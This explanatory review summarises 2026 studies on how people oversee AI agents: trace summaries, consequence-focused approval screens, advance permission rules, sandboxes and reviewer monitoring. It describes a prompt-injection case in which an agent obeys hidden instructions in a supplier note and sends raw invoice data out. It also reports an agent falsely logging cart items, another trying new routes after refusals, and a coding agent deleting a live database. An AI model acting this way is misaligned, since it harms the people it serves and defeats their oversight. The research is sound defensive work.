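Older research on displays and training dealt mostly with gauges, aircraft and simulated vehicles. In 2026, researchers tested three designs made for AI agents: a reorganised trace, an approval screen that shows an action's consequences, and permission rules that users write in advance.

### Reviewing a web agent's trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

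The researchers began with the agent's existing trace, which lists the plan, every action and the reason for it, with summaries and screenshots. Participants gave the agent several jobs at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct figure.

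The trace was so long and repetitive that people read it selectively. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the details only if something seemed wrong. One person saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it". Another believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

The researchers then tried three shorter summaries of finished jobs. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written answer that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required, shown with the assumptions the agent had made. Each summary came with its own set of questions, so easier questions might explain some of the difference.

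Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Developers make a similar mistake when they approve a good plan and assume that the agent followed it. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows sensible steps but not whether the agent carried out each one correctly.

For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it took the reader to the supporting part of the trace. A separate list showed the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium question, this list could include the assumption that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two people had noticed that assumption.

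Twelve new people judged four answers on the old screen and four on the new one, with about five minutes for each. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

| Result | Old screen | New screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
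| Average time when people missed an error | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7, when people caught an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when people accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster on the new screen. This was a medium-sized improvement of 0.65 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.65), but with so few people the 95% interval ran from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, or no effect.

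Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), which the researchers did not consider meaningful. The whole gain came from the two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected on the old screen, and people caught no more of the wrong answers on the new one.

Confidence rose most when people missed an error (g = 0.85). On the old screen, people who accepted an answer were much less sure of it when it was wrong, so a manager could have found many of the errors by sending low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. On the new screen, people were about equally sure of right and wrong answers, and the manager would have found few errors this way. The result is worrying for a design meant to improve oversight, though it is based on only 11 missed errors on each screen.

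The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so the screen showed a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Following the link would get someone to the evidence sooner, but they would still have to doubt the tick to find the error. People also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

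Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that participants could use the web freely and that many did the task themselves, which might have hidden a difference in accuracy between the screens. The figure of 13 out of 24 may also be too high for everyday use, since several participants said they wouldn't go to such trouble outside a study.

### A forbidden result from permitted steps

Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile its supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to its external auditor. The agent follows hidden instructions in one supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Anyone who approves the request releases the data that the company wanted to keep back, even though the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable.

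Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action that is acceptable by itself completes a forbidden workflow. A reviewer who approves actions one at a time can have a good reason for each approval and still allow the forbidden workflow. To see the problem, the reviewer needs to know what the company prohibited and where the file's contents came from. An ordinary approval prompt shows neither, so a reviewer's accounting skill doesn't help unless they open the file.

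The researchers compared four approval screens:

- A plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
- A detailed prompt added the exact tool, file and recipient.
- A full log added the user's original instructions and every earlier step, in order of time.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the full log but organised them around the consequence of the action.

In the invoice example, the ledger showed, in a sentence directly above the decision buttons, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen did not flag this as a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the original instructions. The reviewer could also open the log entries the sentence was based on.

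Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen, each made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were unsafe. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with the plain prompt, 43.3% with the detailed prompt, 32.5% with the full log and 24.2% with the ledger.

The volunteers also refused more legitimate requests as the screens gave them more to read, from 8.3% with the plain prompt to 14.2% with the ledger. In the pooled answers, d′, which measures how well they told safe requests from unsafe ones, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. Their response criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.19, which means they also became more willing to refuse. By the signal detection formulas, roughly a third of the improvement in catching unsafe requests came from better discrimination and the rest from this greater willingness to refuse.

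Most of the improvement came with the full log, and it is uncertain whether reorganising it into the ledger adds anything. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. There is slightly better evidence that the ledger saves time over the log. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the ledger, 38.6 with the log and 16.3 with the plain prompt.

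The ledger had no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. Logs are hardest to piece together in these cases, so one would have hoped the ledger would help most there. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress too much and that a diagram of how each file came from earlier ones might work better.

Every consequence sentence in the experiment was correct. In practice, software would have to write these sentences, and a confident but wrong one could mislead people, as the green ticks may have. The researchers recommend testing this next.

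They did test the software that would supply the facts, but without human reviewers. It records what the agent actually does, tracks which files came from which, and compares each proposed action with the user's instructions. It flagged 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless actions. When it could block actions automatically, runs with an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate jobs.

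These agents used small language models, and the software needs a complete record of their actions. When the researchers hid part of the record, the software detected only 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, and blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of legitimate jobs completed to 77%. Hossain and colleagues propose letting the software decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

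### Rules written in advance

The same person might decide better before the agent starts, when no prompt is waiting for an answer. Yan simulated a day of emails, travel and purchases with 113 participants. One group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

This group blocked 39.6% of the overreach. After adjustment, that was 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action individually, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. Without the people who joined after random assignment ended, the gap was 25 points.

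Because 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", few decisions were made in advance. Of the 245 unrequested actions the group faced, "allow" rules let 15 through and "never" rules stopped 31. The other 199 triggered prompts, and users approved 133 of them. Users therefore personally approved 90% of the unrequested actions that went ahead.

The rules gave so little protection because their writers chose "ask", but the rule-writers did worse than people with no rules, who reviewed every action, because they approved two-thirds of the prompts instead of two-fifths. If they had refused each kind of prompt as often as the group with no rules, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group did. The experiment doesn't explain why the rule-writers approved more.

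Before the task, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle several similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" about such an action later set the rule to "ask". When the prompts appeared, participants approved 24 of these 56 actions. They may have had a good reason to change their minds in context, or saying yes may have been easier.

Broad categories make it hard to choose a rule stricter than "ask". A rule never to delete anything would have stopped the agent from permanently deleting an old timesheet, but also from removing a duplicate itinerary, as the task required. Every action involving private information in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would not have blocked any necessary action in that category. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for it, though they couldn't have known what the agent would try.

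Yan suggests that the software propose narrower rules based on a user's decisions, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient but still asking about new ones. The user would confirm each rule. This partly addresses the concern that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, although a tired user might confirm a rule as carelessly as they approved the requests. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

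Software also has to identify which rule applies. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to sort agents' tools into categories from their descriptions. Under simulated "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

### Time needed and errors caught

The table compares the approval designs. Differences within each study are more meaningful than differences between studies, because the volunteers judging consequences had to find hidden violations, while the people supervising the simulated day saw overreach described in plain language.

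| Design | Unsafe or unrequested actions stopped | Legitimate actions allowed | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds per decision |
| Detailed prompt | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds per decision |
| Full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds per decision |
| Consequence ledger | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds per decision |
| Approval of all 18 actions | 59.6% | 94.1% | 142 seconds in total |
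| A model approves harmless actions, the user decides the rest | 53.9% | 96.9% | 120 seconds in total |
| Rules written in advance | 39.6% | Similarly high | 129 seconds in total, including writing the rules |

The rules look slow partly because people used them for only one short day. Writing them took about 31 seconds, and answering the remaining prompts took 98. If the rules lasted for weeks, users would spend roughly a third less time than people who approved everything, but they would also stop fewer of the actions they hadn't asked for.

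The ledger takes reviewers twice as long as a plain prompt, which adds up if it appears for every action. If one request in 100 is unsafe and the rates in the table still hold, reviewers using the ledger would catch 76 unsafe requests in every 10,000 requests instead of 45. They would spend about 47 more hours reading, or an hour and a half for each extra catch, and would refuse almost 600 more legitimate requests. That may be worthwhile for payments but not for renaming files, so it makes sense to reserve the ledger for actions with serious consequences.

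The rates would probably not hold after a month of harmless requests, because people become less willing to report a problem when problems are rare. None of these results covers that situation, since half of the ledger study's requests were unsafe and nobody made more than 18 decisions in either study.

Most participants were not experts in the work they checked. Yan excluded people who worked in software, and Hossain and colleagues recruited through social media. The employees who tested the web agent were familiar with agents, but they checked ticket prices and recipes rather than work from their own profession. None of the three programmes compared skilled reviewers with beginners, so the percentages are poor estimates of how many errors an experienced engineer or auditor would catch.

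Some of the findings should still apply to experts. A skilled reviewer can't see where a file came from if the prompt doesn't show it, so adding that history should help experts too, perhaps more than it helped the volunteers. The benefit of arranging the facts in a ledger is harder to predict, because an auditor may spot the important line in a log without it. An expert might distrust an unjustified green tick, or might accept it and move on to the next item.

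### Sandboxes

A company can also rely less on the reviewer by limiting what an agent can do. The usual method is a sandbox, an environment that lets the agent work freely within fixed limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code. The agent can change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both limits on the agent and any programs it starts. The user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to exceed them.

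A sandbox must limit both network and file access. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out a secret key it found in the files, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system to escape the sandbox. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes a similar arrangement, in which commands run automatically but without network access.

A sandbox around the test folder would protect the storage engineer better than any of the screens. The deletion command with the wrong path would fail, however tired the engineer was. The engineer would also see fewer prompts, and each would be for an unusual action by the agent. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic presents sandboxing partly as a remedy for approval fatigue. But people may not read the remaining prompts more carefully, since the people in Yan's study who saw fewer prompts did not catch more overreach.

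A sandbox protects a system only as well as the limits people set for it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, attribute a coding agent's deletion of a live database in July 2025 to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to the live system during development work. Of the 21 agent products they examined, 16 let users set such limits. Only two offered a way to tighten them again, so permissions tend to grow as users click "always allow".

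A sandbox also does not prevent harm that stays within its limits. If the company in the invoice example permits its agent to send files to the auditor, the raw rows go out by a permitted route. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort on agent safety limits into this kind of containment, and acknowledges that many of its most surprising security failures occurred there. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that some of those failures involved permitted routes out of the sandbox, and that Anthropic revised its designs as a result.

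Sandboxes can also be awkward to use. *SideKernel* (2026), which introduces a new sandbox for Mac computers, includes a survey of 68 people who used coding agents. Twenty-six were using a sandbox and seven had given one up. Only 9 of the 26 said they had no significant difficulties. The survey is small and comes from the developer of a competing product, but it suggests why someone might go back to approval prompts or run the agent with no limits.

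### Approving whole plans

Approving a plan for the whole job also reduces the number of prompts. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, so they evidently consider the plans.

But a user who approves a plan can't approve decisions that the agent hasn't reached yet. The plan for the aquarium question could have been sound, because the agent had to guess the youth price only after it failed to find one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite research by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

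One compromise is to have people confirm the agent's progress at checkpoints during the job. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred this to confirming only at the end. Their preference doesn't show that checkpoints help people catch more errors, because people have also preferred designs with which they caught fewer. But an error found at an early checkpoint hasn't yet spoiled the rest of the work.

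Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether a refusal covers one action or the whole approach. This would help the developer whose agent responded to several refusals by trying another route. A user who rules out deleting any customer records shouldn't have to recognise and refuse every command that would delete them.

### Monitoring the reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations measure how well people are reviewing, instead of assuming that a person who clicks "approve" has checked. Theirs is a position paper, and it doesn't test the proposals. They suggest watching for several warning signs:

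- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- Reviews take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.
- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less often.
- The reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

All of these signs are ambiguous. A reviewer may disagree less because the agent has improved and work faster because of practice. Review time distinguished careful from careless checking when programmers looked for silent defects, but it would not have done so with the redesigned trace, where people spent an average of 230 seconds on the errors they caught and 234 on the errors they missed.

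Planted errors test reviewers more directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses them should take a break, switch to other work or get more training. An organisation would also have to count false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

The proposals also include checks on the agent. An auditor can compare the agent's summary of its work with the raw record of its actions, which might have caught the third item in the shopping cart. Another check is to give the agent an impossible job, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it admits it can't do it.

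Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. The measurements could also become unreliable once reviewers know about them. If an employer rewards long reviews, a reviewer can leave the screen open for a minute before pressing the same button.

Several of their other proposals don't require watching anyone. They recommend limiting the length of sessions, rotating people between supervising and doing the work by hand, and removing targets that reward volume. They would also avoid having someone approve the agent's work if that person benefits when it goes through. Almost everyone who supervises their own coding agent has this conflict of interest, including a developer with a deadline in three hours.
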